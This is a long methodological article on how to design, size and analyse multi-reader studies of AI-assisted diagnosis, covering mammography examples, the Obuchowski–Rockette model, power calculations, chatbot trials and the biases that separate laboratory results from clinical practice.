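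The researchers selected mammograms from 500 women, 250 of whom had cancer, and did not tell the readers that the sample was enriched with cancers. A biopsy confirmed every cancer. For the other women, the reference standard was a benign biopsy or 24 months without a cancer diagnosis. After a pilot session, every reader judged all 500 cases unaided over six weeks. After a month's break from the cases, they judged them again in a new order with the AI, which displayed a heatmap and risk scores. The study was fully crossed, with 17,000 readings.

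| Unaided → with AI | Junior residents | Senior residents | Consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 56.9% → 61.6% | 55.4% → 64.1% | 68.5% → 70.5% |
| Specificity | 94.6% → 96.3% | 96.7% → 96.7% | 96% → 97% |
| Accuracy | 75.8% → 78.9% | 76.1% → 80.4% | 82.3% → 83.9% |
| Seconds per case | 70.0 → 50.1 | 58.2 → 50.1 | 81.0 → 70.2 |

With the AI, the average junior resident found about 12 more of the 250 cancers, and the average senior resident found about 22 more. These gains in sensitivity were statistically significant, and so were the residents' gains in accuracy. The consultants' gains were not significant, but with only four consultants, the results are compatible with a change in sensitivity from a 1.9-point loss to a 6.4-point gain.

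The primary outcome, AUC, rose by 0.008 for junior residents and 0.027 for senior residents, and neither change was significant. Part of the reason this result is weaker than the one for sensitivity may be that the researchers tested AUC with a method that allows for differences between readers, and sensitivity with one that may not. The abstract still concludes that AI "significantly improved diagnostic performance" among residents, but the paper's closing section calls the overall effect on accuracy modest.

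The AUCs are hard to interpret. The senior residents' unaided AUC is 0.85 in the abstract but 0.87 in one passage of the results. Goh and colleagues also describe collecting only a yes-or-no answer on malignancy. An AUC calculated from yes-or-no answers is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is about 0.76 for unaided junior residents. The paper reports 0.84 or 0.85 for them, so the readers presumably also gave graded ratings, on a scale that the paper does not explain.

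A bigger problem is the reading order. Every reader used the AI in the second session, after six weeks of practice on the same 500 mammograms, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of practice. It is decent evidence that residents did better in the second session, but weaker evidence that the AI was the reason. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, particularly for reading speed, and cite logistical constraints. Giving half the readers the AI in the first session would have required no extra readings.

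### When the case is a written task and the AI is a chatbot

Many of these steps carry over to chatbots. A case can be a written scenario, such as a patient's symptoms or a voter's circumstances, and the reader can choose a course of action and rate their confidence in it. The FDA has not yet issued comparable guidance for such studies. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA proposed testing a device on benchmarks and then confirming its performance clinically, an approach loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. MedTech Dive noted that the paper is not new policy or guidance.

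The biggest difference is that readers no longer see the same aid. Image software typically analyses a scan once and shows every reader the same marks. A chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, and can vary even when two users type the same thing. Suppose ten people work on a scenario about a voter who recently moved to another county. Seven mention the move and get the right registration rule, while three leave it out and get the wrong one. There is then no single chatbot error on this case for all ten readers to catch or miss. The researchers hold access to the chatbot constant, but not its answers, so the result reflects the readers' skill at asking as well as their judgement of the answers.

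Researchers can give every reader the same aid by saving one chatbot answer per scenario. The study then works much like one in radiology and measures how well people judge the chatbot's answers. But if the saved answer came from a prompt containing the full scenario, all ten readers would see the right rule, and the three failures would disappear from the results. The failures would also mostly disappear if readers could paste the whole scenario into the chatbot. Real users have no text to paste and have to work out for themselves which facts matter.

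Letting readers write their own prompts captures those failures but makes the results noisier. The researchers should save every conversation so that they can tell whether a wrong decision followed a bad answer or a good answer that the reader misread. They also need to keep the same model version, settings and tools, such as web search, throughout the study, since an update between sessions would change the aid. With enough readers, they can randomly assign some to saved answers and others to a live chatbot. If the saved answers came from complete prompts, the difference between the two groups gives a rough estimate of how much worse people do when they have to write the prompts themselves.

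Washout is also a bigger problem. People are likely to remember a story about a patient better than one mammogram among hundreds, and a chatbot's explanation can teach them something they will still know a month later. It is safer for each reader to see each scenario only once, which can be done by stopping after the first session of the Latin-square schedule above. Every reader then judges two blocks with the AI and two without, for a total of 400 readings. A reader may still apply what the chatbot taught them in one block to the next unaided one, so if the scenarios are closely related, each reader should work only with the AI or only without it.

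The training that participants receive has to match what the product's intended users will get. An hour of coaching in prompt writing would be reasonable for hospital staff who will take the same course, but it would make members of the public look more skilled than they are. The rule that test cases must be independent of the AI's development is also harder to follow with chatbots, because a scenario published online may already be in a chatbot's training data, and one with web search might find the scenario and its answer. Newly written, unpublished scenarios avoid both problems.

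The reference standard needs more work too, since a written question can have several acceptable answers. Asking readers to choose between set options, such as calling an ambulance, seeing a doctor this week or staying at home, makes scoring simple, but it can also suggest an action they hadn't thought of. If readers answer in their own words, experts have to agree beforehand which answers are acceptable and which are dangerous, then grade the responses blind. Blind grading is easier if the experts see only a list of the actions each reader proposed, since full answers can retain a chatbot's phrasing.

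## Analysing the readings and choosing how many readers and cases

An MRMC study yields thousands of readings, but they come from a few people and a few hundred cases, so they are not independent. Nearly all readers find the same cases hard, and a cautious reader is cautious with every case. In the part of VIPER described above, 20 readers made 3,080 readings of cancer-free cases, and the standard error of specificity was 0.040. If the readings had been independent, it could not have exceeded 0.009, the square root of 0.25/3,080. The 3,080 readings therefore gave no more information about specificity than 156 independent readings would have.

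Researchers who treat correlated findings as independent can mistake chance for a real effect. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticizes a study in which 11 radiologists interpreted many of the same 50 cases, producing over 16,000 findings. The researchers compared performance with a z-test, which assumes that every finding is independent, so they probably overstated the statistical significance. A test can also lose precision and understate significance if it ignores that the same reader's aided and unaided judgements of a case tend to agree.

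The problem also affects literature reviews. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung nodule detection on CT scans, included only MRMC studies. None of these studies reported the paired data or within-reader correlations that a proper pooled analysis requires. The reviewers warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow and call their findings exploratory.

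### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

Two methods from the 1990s allow for chance differences both between readers and between cases. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz (1992) left out each case in turn, recalculated each reader's AUC, and analysed how much it changed. Obuchowski and Rockette (1995) modelled the readers' AUCs directly, with errors correlated because the readers judge the same cases. Later work showed that the first method is a special case of the second, and researchers still combine them. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a 2026 study of dental X-rays, left out each of 56 cases in turn within an Obuchowski–Rockette analysis.

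The model is:

**AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ**

- **AUCᵢⱼ** is the AUC that reader j achieves in condition i, which is either aided or unaided.
- **μ** is the overall average.
- **τᵢ** is the effect of condition i. The study aims to estimate τ for aided reading minus τ for unaided reading.
- **Rⱼ** is reader j's general skill compared with the average reader's. Its variance is var(reader).
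- **(τR)ᵢⱼ** is the part of reader j's performance that is specific to condition i, since the AI helps some readers more than others. Its variance is var(test-by-reader), because radiologists usually compare two imaging tests.
- **εᵢⱼ** is the remaining error, with variance var(error). According to Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, it reflects both the random selection of cases and the fact that a reader may interpret the same image differently on another occasion.

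The last three terms are random, with an average of zero and a normal distribution. The errors are correlated because a set of cases that happens to be easy raises everyone's AUC. Three covariances describe this:

- **Cov1** links the same reader's errors in the two conditions.
- **Cov2** links two readers' errors in the same condition.
- **Cov3** links two readers' errors in different conditions.

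The model assumes that Cov3 is not negative and is no larger than Cov1 or Cov2. These constraints matter most when the two conditions are nearly alike, as two versions of the same AI might be. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) found in simulations of such comparisons that an analysis without the constraints can produce negative variance estimates, even though a variance cannot be negative. The model also works for sensitivity or specificity in place of AUC.

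### The variance of the difference

To find how precisely a fully crossed study measures the AI's effect, start with one reader's aided AUC minus their unaided AUC. The overall average μ and the reader's general skill Rⱼ appear in both, so they cancel. This is the main advantage of having each reader work in both conditions. The rest takes three steps:

1. The variance of one reader's difference is 2 × [var(test-by-reader) + var(error) − Cov1]. Cov1 comes off because an easy set of cases raises both of the reader's scores.
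2. The covariance between two readers' differences is Cov2 + Cov2 − Cov3 − Cov3, or 2(Cov2 − Cov3).
3. The variance of the average over r readers is the sum of r such variances and r(r − 1) such covariances, divided by r².

This gives:

**Variance = (2/r) × [var(test-by-reader) + var(error) − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]**

The square root of this variance is the standard error of the AI's measured effect. As the number of readers grows, the variance falls towards 2(Cov2 − Cov3), because all the readers share the same cases. Doubling the number of cases halves var(error) and the three covariances. But var(test-by-reader) stays the same, because adding cases gives no information about how much the AI helps readers who weren't in the study. Even with unlimited cases, the variance would be (2/r) × var(test-by-reader).

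### How many readers and cases

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, by Stephen Hillis and Kevin Schartz, works through an example based on a study by Carolyn Van Dyke. Five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear. No AI was involved, but the arithmetic is the same. The average AUC was 0.941 with one kind of scan and 0.897 with the other, a difference of 0.044. The 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.088. The estimates for the formula were:

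| Quantity | Estimate with 114 cases |
|---|---|
| var(test-by-reader) | 0.00020040 |
| var(error) | 0.00080229 |
| Cov1 | 0.00034661 |
| Cov2 | 0.00034407 |
| Cov3 | 0.00023903 |

The term var(test-by-reader) is half the variance across readers of the true difference between conditions. An estimate of 0.0002 means that the true differences for 95% of readers fall within a band about 0.08 wide. If the average gain were 0.05, those readers' gains would range from about 0.01 to 0.09.

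Putting the estimates into the formula gives these standard errors for the difference in AUC:

| | 100 cases | 500 cases | 5,000 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 readers | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 readers | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 50 readers | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Unlimited readers | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0 |

Suppose researchers have 10 readers and 100 cases, and can collect five times as many readings. Adding 40 readers would cut the standard error only from 0.019 to 0.016, while adding 400 cases would cut it to 0.010. With three readers, however, going from 500 cases to 5,000 would reduce the standard error only slightly.

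To choose a size, researchers set the *power*, which is the chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true difference is d. The usual target is at least 80%. Power depends on two quantities, where B stands for everything in the square brackets of the variance formula:

**λ = d² / Variance**

**Degrees of freedom = (r − 1) × [B / (B − r(Cov2 − Cov3))]²**

λ measures how far the true difference stands out from chance error, and the degrees of freedom reflect how well the study can estimate that error. Software uses both to calculate the power from a noncentral F distribution. For seven readers and 148 cases, researchers first multiply var(error) and the covariances by 114/148. For a true difference of 0.05, this gives a λ of 8.44, 29.1 degrees of freedom and a power of 80.2%.

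These are the smallest numbers of cases that give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level:

| Readers | Cases | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None below 2,000 | – |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

The total work barely changes between five and eight readers, so the choice depends on whether readers or cases are harder to obtain. The case numbers assume the same mix as in the original study, so 213 cases means 84 patients with a tear and 129 without. That is more than most studies have, since Hillis gives the typical size as 4 to 10 readers and 25 to 100 cases of each kind.

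Three readers are too few to estimate the variation between readers well, a problem that the table of standard errors does not show. The test therefore requires stronger evidence. Even with unlimited cases, the difference would have to exceed 4.3 standard errors, compared with about 2 in a large study, and the power would be only about 62%.

The choice of d matters as much as anything else in the calculation. Hillis and Schartz recommend starting with the smallest difference that would matter to patients, rather than the difference seen in a pilot study. If 0.03 would matter but researchers plan for 0.05 to save money, they have less than 80% power to detect differences between 0.03 and 0.05. If the result is then non-significant, they may not be able to tell whether the AI is useful.

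Estimates of the variances should come from a pilot or a similar earlier study, although few published studies report them. Otherwise, researchers can use cautious guesses. In one example, a researcher expects an average AUC of at least 0.85 and expects the true difference between conditions to vary little from reader to reader. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, six readers would need 172 cases to detect a difference of 0.06. Such figures are only a first approximation. For the Van Dyke study, a standard formula for guessing var(error) gives a value 36% higher than the estimate from the data.

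### Fixed and random readers and cases

The calculations so far treat both readers and cases as *random*, meaning that they stand for a larger population. Researchers can instead treat either as *fixed*, so that the conclusion applies only to those in the study. The Van Dyke example with five readers shows how much this saves:

| Analysis | Cases needed | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
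| Readers and cases random | 213 | Readers like these do better on cases like these |
| Readers fixed, cases random | 126 | These five readers do better on cases like these |
| Readers random, cases fixed | 166 | Readers like these do better on these 166 cases |

Treating readers as fixed removes var(test-by-reader) from the formula. The study then needs 87 fewer cases, but it no longer supports any claim about other radiologists, whom a developer wants to sell to and a regulator wants to protect. If the five readers were unusually good at spotting the AI's mistakes, the analysis would not account for that.

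Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. With fewer, they suggest treating the readers as fixed and presenting the result as a first step. Researchers should decide whether to treat readers as fixed before they see the data, because doing so can make a non-significant result significant.

### When each reader works in only one condition

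Some studies have to use different readers for the two conditions, for example because a chatbot's explanations would affect later unaided work. A reader's general skill then no longer cancels. With r readers in each condition, all judging the same cases, the variance becomes:

**Variance = (2/r) × [var(reader) + var(test-by-reader) + var(error) − Cov3 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]**

Hillis and Schartz compare the two designs at 80.1% power. The fully crossed design needs 8 readers and 134 cases, for 2,144 readings. The design with separate readers needs 10 readers in each condition and 135 cases, for 2,700 readings. The increase in readings is modest, but the study has to recruit 20 readers instead of 8.

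That total is realistic only if the readers are very similar in skill. If readers' true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.04, differences in skill between two groups of ten would produce a standard error of about 0.018 even with unlimited cases. That is already slightly too large to give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05.

### Sizing a noninferiority study

For AUC, where higher is better, the assumption that a noninferiority test tries to reject becomes:

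**AUC unaided − AUC aided ≥ M**

To plan the study, researchers can use the same power calculation as before, but replace d with the gain they expect from the AI plus the margin M. If they expect a gain of 0.02 and set a margin of 0.03, the sum is 0.05, and the numbers of readers and cases are the same as in the table above.

Assuming that the AI will improve AUC makes the study appear to need fewer readers and cases. If the AI's true effect on AUC is zero and the margin is still 0.03, the same formula gives about 650 cases for eight readers, instead of 134. Five readers could not reach 80% power with any number of cases. Researchers who expect the AI only to save time should therefore assume no gain in AUC when they choose the number of readers and cases.

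A study can test for improvement in one measure and noninferiority in another. *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* did this with 12 readers. To detect a 10-point gain in sensitivity with 85% power, the study needed at least 223 cases with tooth decay. To show with 95% power that specificity fell by less than 10 points, it needed at least 96 cases without decay. The second number is small largely because the margin is wide, allowing the AI to cause almost ten extra false alarms per 100 healthy teeth.

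### Users and tasks in trials of language models

In a trial of a chatbot, users take the place of readers, and tasks the place of cases. The outcome is often a yes or no, such as whether the user chose the right action, and each user may do only a few tasks. Researchers can analyse the individual answers with a *mixed model*, which combines fixed effects, such as access to the AI, with random effects. Kwon and colleagues' ultrasound study, described earlier, also used mixed models for its yes-or-no measures, and used the Obuchowski–Rockette method for AUC.

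Let p be the probability that user j gets task k right, and let x be 1 with the AI and 0 without it:

**log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x + uⱼ + tₖ + x(vⱼ + wₖ)**

- **β₀** sets the chance of success for an average user on an average task without the AI.
- **β₁** is the AI's average effect.
- **uⱼ** is the user's general ability and **tₖ** is how easy the task is. Statisticians call these *random intercepts*.
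- **vⱼ** is how much more, or less, the AI helps this user than the average user, and **wₖ** is the same for this task. These are *random slopes*.

Users and tasks are *crossed* random effects, because each user does several tasks and several users do each task. In lme4, a widely used R package, the model is written `correct ~ ai + (1 + ai | user) + (1 + ai | task)`. The slope vⱼ corresponds to the test-by-reader term, and wₖ corresponds to Cov2 − Cov3, since it captures luck in the choice of tasks that affects every user. If each user works in only one condition, researchers can't separate vⱼ from uⱼ, so they leave vⱼ out. They can keep wₖ as long as some users do each task with AI and others do it without.

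The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so the effect of β₁ in percentage points depends on the user's starting chance of success. A β₁ of 0.7, for example, roughly doubles the odds. That would raise a 50% chance of success to 67%, but a 12% chance to only 22%. Researchers should therefore also report the predicted change in percentage points for the users and tasks they care about.

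Many studies include random intercepts but leave out random slopes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, had 42 physicians diagnose 40 written cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The statistical model of the 3,360 answers had random intercepts for physicians, cases and physician-case pairs, but no random slopes. It allowed the effect of the suggestions to differ between mid-level and senior physicians, but within each group it treated the effect on the log-odds of success as the same for every physician and every case, even though the AI's main diagnosis was right in 36 cases and wrong in 4.

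All 42 physicians improved, by 17.5 to 35 points, so they almost certainly did better on these cases in the second round. The size of the gain on other rare diseases is less certain than the analysis suggests. Cases varied far more than physicians, with an estimated variance of 517 compared with 8 on the log-odds scale. Those values are too extreme to take literally, but they suggest that adding cases to a similar study would be more informative than adding physicians.

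### The danger of using few tasks

A trial can have thousands of users and still provide little evidence about tasks in general. Suppose an AI's benefit varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With five tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of 6.7 points (15 divided by the square root of 5) and a 95% margin of error of almost 19 points. With 50 tasks, the margin would be about 4 points. But if 10,000 users each did the same five tasks, half with the AI and half without, an analysis that treated the tasks as fixed would give a margin of no more than about 2 points.

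Psychologists met this problem earlier, because they often show many people the same few pictures or sentences. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) showed that ignoring variation in either people or stimuli can badly bias the results. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* showed that in crossed designs, adding participants usually raises power only up to a limit, which may be low if there are few stimuli.

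In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians completed a median of five diagnostic cases each, and those with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* compares this with a trial in which 92 physicians each worked on five cases about managing patients, and GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). The difference between the two results could mean that GPT-4 helps more with management than with diagnosis, or it could come from the particular cases, the information they contained or the scoring. The trials used too few cases to tell which.

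Researchers can use a statistical model to try to estimate effects on tasks they did not test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks and fitted a model that pooled information across the tasks. For the three core tasks, the model estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.69 to 2.35. For new participants and a new task of the same type, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both intervals range from a reduction in success to more than a doubling. The second interval also depends partly on the model's assumptions, because five tasks provide little information about how tasks vary.

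The trial also shows how a power calculation can go wrong. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control group would complete all three core tasks, but only 6.6% did, which left far fewer successes to compare.

The best remedy is to use more tasks and give each user a random selection. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) gave each of 32 clinicians only 25 patients, drawn at random from a pool of 195, but covered 192 of them in total. The main model had random intercepts for clinicians and patients, and a second model, used as a check, also let the AI's effect vary between clinicians. When tasks take weeks and a trial has room for only five, researchers can treat the tasks as fixed and limit their claim to those five.

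## Why results in a reading study differ from results at work

The calculations above account for chance in the choice of readers and cases, but not for the possibility that people read differently in a study than at work. Adding readers or cases doesn't correct for any such difference.

### The laboratory effect

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared nine experienced radiologists' decisions on screening mammograms in the clinic with their decisions when they re-read the same mammograms in a laboratory. The researchers mixed these with mammograms that none of the nine had read before, and enriched both sets. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (p < 0.01).

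A laboratory study may therefore understate how well radiologists perform and exaggerate how much they vary. But part of the gap may be due to software that marks suspicious areas, which Gur's radiologists had in the clinic but not in the laboratory (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013, *Screening Mammography*).

Soh and colleagues tried to keep everything else the same. They gave ten expert readers of screening mammograms in Australia 200 examinations each, all of which the reader had reported in the previous five years. A full set contained 10 cancers the reader had caught, 10 the reader had missed, 20 false alarms and 160 correct negatives. Five sets had fewer missed cancers because there weren't enough available. Five readers judged their set twice, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory that imitated it. The other five judged theirs in the laboratory without the women's earlier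 mammograms.

The researchers measured agreement with the original reports using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.72 at the workplace, 0.73 in the laboratory and 0.69 without earlier mammograms. As a baseline, five more experts read one set twice under identical conditions, and the agreement between their two readings was 0.77. So most of the disagreement between test and clinic was the ordinary inconsistency that occurs when people judge the same image twice. But agreement varied between readers and was only moderate in 6 of the 15 individual comparisons.

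Unlike Gur's radiologists, these readers tended to do better in the test. Their overall scores rose significantly in 4 of the 15 comparisons, possibly because they found more cancers, although the change in sensitivity was not significant. The choice of cases may explain much of this. In a full set, half the cancers were ones the reader had missed at work, so clinical sensitivity was fixed at 50%. Some of those misses were probably lapses that the reader would not repeat. The baseline group, whose own mistakes had not affected the choice of cases, found 70% of the cancers both times. If the ten readers also found 70% in their own sets, their sensitivity would appear to rise from 50% without any change in how they read.

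Case selection can also make radiologists score lower in a test than in the clinic. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared 83 US radiologists' scores on test mammograms with their records in practice. Their sensitivity averaged 87% in practice but 69% in the tests, where an expert panel's view of which women needed recall helped set the standard. The test mammograms were much harder than everyday ones. When the researchers looked up how radiologists, mostly different ones, had originally judged these mammograms in the clinic, the results were no better than in the tests. Measured against cancer diagnoses, sensitivity was 72 to 83% in the tests and 73 to 83% in the clinic, while specificity was 62 to 69% in the tests and 47 to 62% in the clinic.

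The same study compared radiologists' performance in a test with their performance in practice. For tests with 15 cancers that were hard to detect, the correlation was 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity. For tests with 30 cancers, both correlations were close to zero. Chance partly explains these weak correlations, because the clinical records contained an average of only 26 cancers per radiologist, which gives a typical error of about 7 percentage points in sensitivity. Still, a reading study is more reliable evidence about a group of readers than about any one of them.

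Location alone probably has little effect on how well radiologists read. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 test readings at workshops with 237 at workplaces, by a total of 335 Australian radiologists, and found no significant difference in performance. However, the radiologists knew they were taking a test in both places.

### Common cancers and trustworthy alerts

How often readers expect to find something differs between work and a study. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 100 test cases, half of them cancers, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Only about 1% of the cases in that workload showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory. Radiologists missed more of the cancers during normal work, where cancer was rare, than in the laboratory. Someone who has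 seen hundreds of healthy scans in a row may search less thoroughly, or require stronger evidence before recalling a patient. However, the laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference.

High prevalence usually makes readers more willing to call a case positive, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. A recall rate well above the clinic's is a sign that this may have happened. In Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues' *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (2019), five radiologists judged 200 mammograms, a tenth of which showed cancer. With no limit on recalls, they recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the women, compared with an Australian standard of 10% for first screenings. When the researchers limited them to 10%, their median sensitivity fell from 80% to 55%, while specificity rose from 81%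 to 95%. The limit allowed only as many recalls as there were cancers, so each false alarm meant missing a cancer, but the result still shows how much measured sensitivity can depend on readers' freedom to recall.

Prevalence also changes how far a reader should trust the AI. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct. With prevalence p, it equals:

**Positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]**

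Suppose an AI has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% everywhere. These are its results for 10,000 women:

| Share with cancer | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct | Cancer risk when there is no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in many studies | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 0.7%, as in screening | 63 | 993 | 6% | 0.08% |

A reader who follows every alert is right nine times in ten in the enriched study, but would be right only once in seventeen in screening. Readers who learn this at work may start to dismiss alerts quickly, including some of the 63 correct ones. The study would miss this change because it would have measured how people respond to an AI that is usually right. Recalculating the predictive value for the real prevalence gives the correct figure for screening, but does not account for the change in readers' behaviour.

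### Other ways a study can mislead

A study's results can be too high or too low if its cases and readers don't represent ordinary work. *From Anatomy to Pathology* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 92 still ultrasound images, 63% of which showed disease, and used a textbook as its reference standard. A clinician at a bedside sees moving images, many of them unclear or normal, so the model's errors and the benefit of its advice may differ there. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing readers' unaided scores in the study with their records at work, or with how clinicians originally judged the same cases.

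The reference standard can hide the benefit of an AI that finds cancers radiologists miss. Suppose 100 women in an archive had cancer, but radiologists caught only 80 cases and nobody followed up the other 20 women. A study that relies on the archive's diagnoses will count those 20 as healthy. Unaided radiologists will look better than they are, because a radiologist has already found all 80 of the study's cancers. If an AI helps readers spot 10 of the remaining 20, the study will record 10 false alarms. This is a form of *reference-standard bias*. Leaving out patients without a confirmed diagnosis, the other mistake described earlier, causes *verification bias*. Linking every patient's records to a cancer registry for several years reduces both biases.

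Readers in a study also often lack information they would have at work, such as a patient's symptoms or earlier scans. Earlier scans can help because a shadow that hasn't changed in five years is less worrying than a new one, but evidence from mammography suggests the effect is modest. In *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, eight experienced readers judged architectural distortions, where breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, more accurately when they had earlier mammograms. Their accuracy did not differ significantly for calcifications, masses or other types of lesion.

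Finally, readers in a study know that no patient depends on their answers, and the FDA warns that this may change how they behave. A false alarm has no consequences for them, so they may recall too many patients, as Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues suggest their radiologists did. They may also take less care, which would lower both sensitivity and specificity. A participant who decides when a fictional voter should register has even less at stake, while a real voter might check the date with the election office. Paying for correct answers gives people a reason to try, but doesn't recreate the consequences of a mistake.

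| Source of bias | Likely direction | Sign that it is present | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative readers or cases | Either; overstates the AI's benefit if cases are of the kind it helps with most | Unaided scores differ from those at work | Consecutive cases from several sites; typical users as readers |
| High prevalence | Sensitivity too high, specificity too low | Readers recall far more patients than at work | Fewer positive cases; test cases hidden in normal work |
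| Memory of earlier readings | Favours the condition that comes second | Scores rise between sessions in both conditions | A swapped order and a long enough washout |
| Missing or imperfect reference standard | Can hide cancers that readers find only with AI | Many patients without follow-up; AI "false alarms" that later prove to be cancer | The same long follow-up for everyone |
| Absent clinical information | Unaided readers do too badly | Scores rise when readers get the missing information | The records and earlier images available at work |
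| No patient at stake | Too many recalls, or too little care | Recall rates or reading times unlike those at work | Comparison with clinical records, then a trial in live use |

### When a shared bias cancels

Researchers usually want to know the difference between aided and unaided performance, so a bias that affects both equally has little effect on the result. If laboratory conditions lower unaided sensitivity from 80% to 75% and aided sensitivity from 85% to 80%, the AI's benefit is still 5 percentage points. The wider spread between readers that Gur and colleagues found in the laboratory can also largely cancel out if each reader works both with and without the AI.

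A bias doesn't cancel out if it changes how many errors the AI could prevent or how readers respond to its advice, and high prevalence can do both. In an invented example, the AI marks 60% of the cancers that unaided readers miss, and the readers act on some of those marks.

| Per 100 cancers | Missed without AI | Missed cancers that the AI marks | Extra cancers found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At work | 20 | 12 | 6 |
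| Study with more alert readers | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Study with more trusting readers | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Study with readers who are both | 10 | 6 | 5 |

Depending on how readers react, the study could understate the AI's benefit by half or overstate it by two thirds. When both reactions occur, the two errors happen to offset each other, so the result is close to the truth.

Readers in a study may also lack information they would have at work, such as earlier scans. If the AI alerts them to something they would normally have noticed from an earlier scan, the measured benefit includes help they wouldn't need at work. Giving readers the same incomplete records with and without the AI doesn't solve this, because the AI can make up for some of the missing information.

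### Computer-aided detection in practice

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, an older technology, provides an example of these problems. It marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether to act on them. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998.

Some early studies estimated the benefit of CAD without measuring readers who were using it. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a retrospective study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers. CAD could have reduced those misses by 77%, but only if radiologists had acted on every correct mark.

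In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists judged 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found later, between screenings. With CAD, the share of cancers they recalled rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women from 16.9% to 23.9%. Across all readings, that came to 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones, or about two false recalls for each additional correct one. In a screening programme with 7 cancers per 1,000 women, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would produce roughly 100 false recalls for each additional correct one. The trade-off looked far better in the study because cancers made up a much larger share of its cases than they would in screening.

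The most encouraging evidence came from live use. Freer and Ulissey (2001) followed 12,860 women at a community breast centre, where radiologists read each mammogram first without computer-aided detection (CAD) and then immediately with it. The radiologists found 41 cancers without CAD and 49 with it, a gain of 19.5%, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. They dismissed 97.4% of CAD's marks. Some of the gain may have come from the sequential reading order rather than from CAD, and it amounted to only eight cancers.

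Radiologists adopted CAD slowly until Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for it in 2002. They used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, but for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008 (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, 2015). CAD eventually cost more than $400 million a year.

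In 2007, Imaging Technology News reported a large study of CAD in practice, led by Joshua Fenton. The researchers linked 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states, taken between 1998 and 2002, to records of later cancer diagnoses. Seven of the facilities had introduced CAD during that time, which allowed a comparison before and after:

| Seven facilities that adopted CAD | Before | After |
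|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

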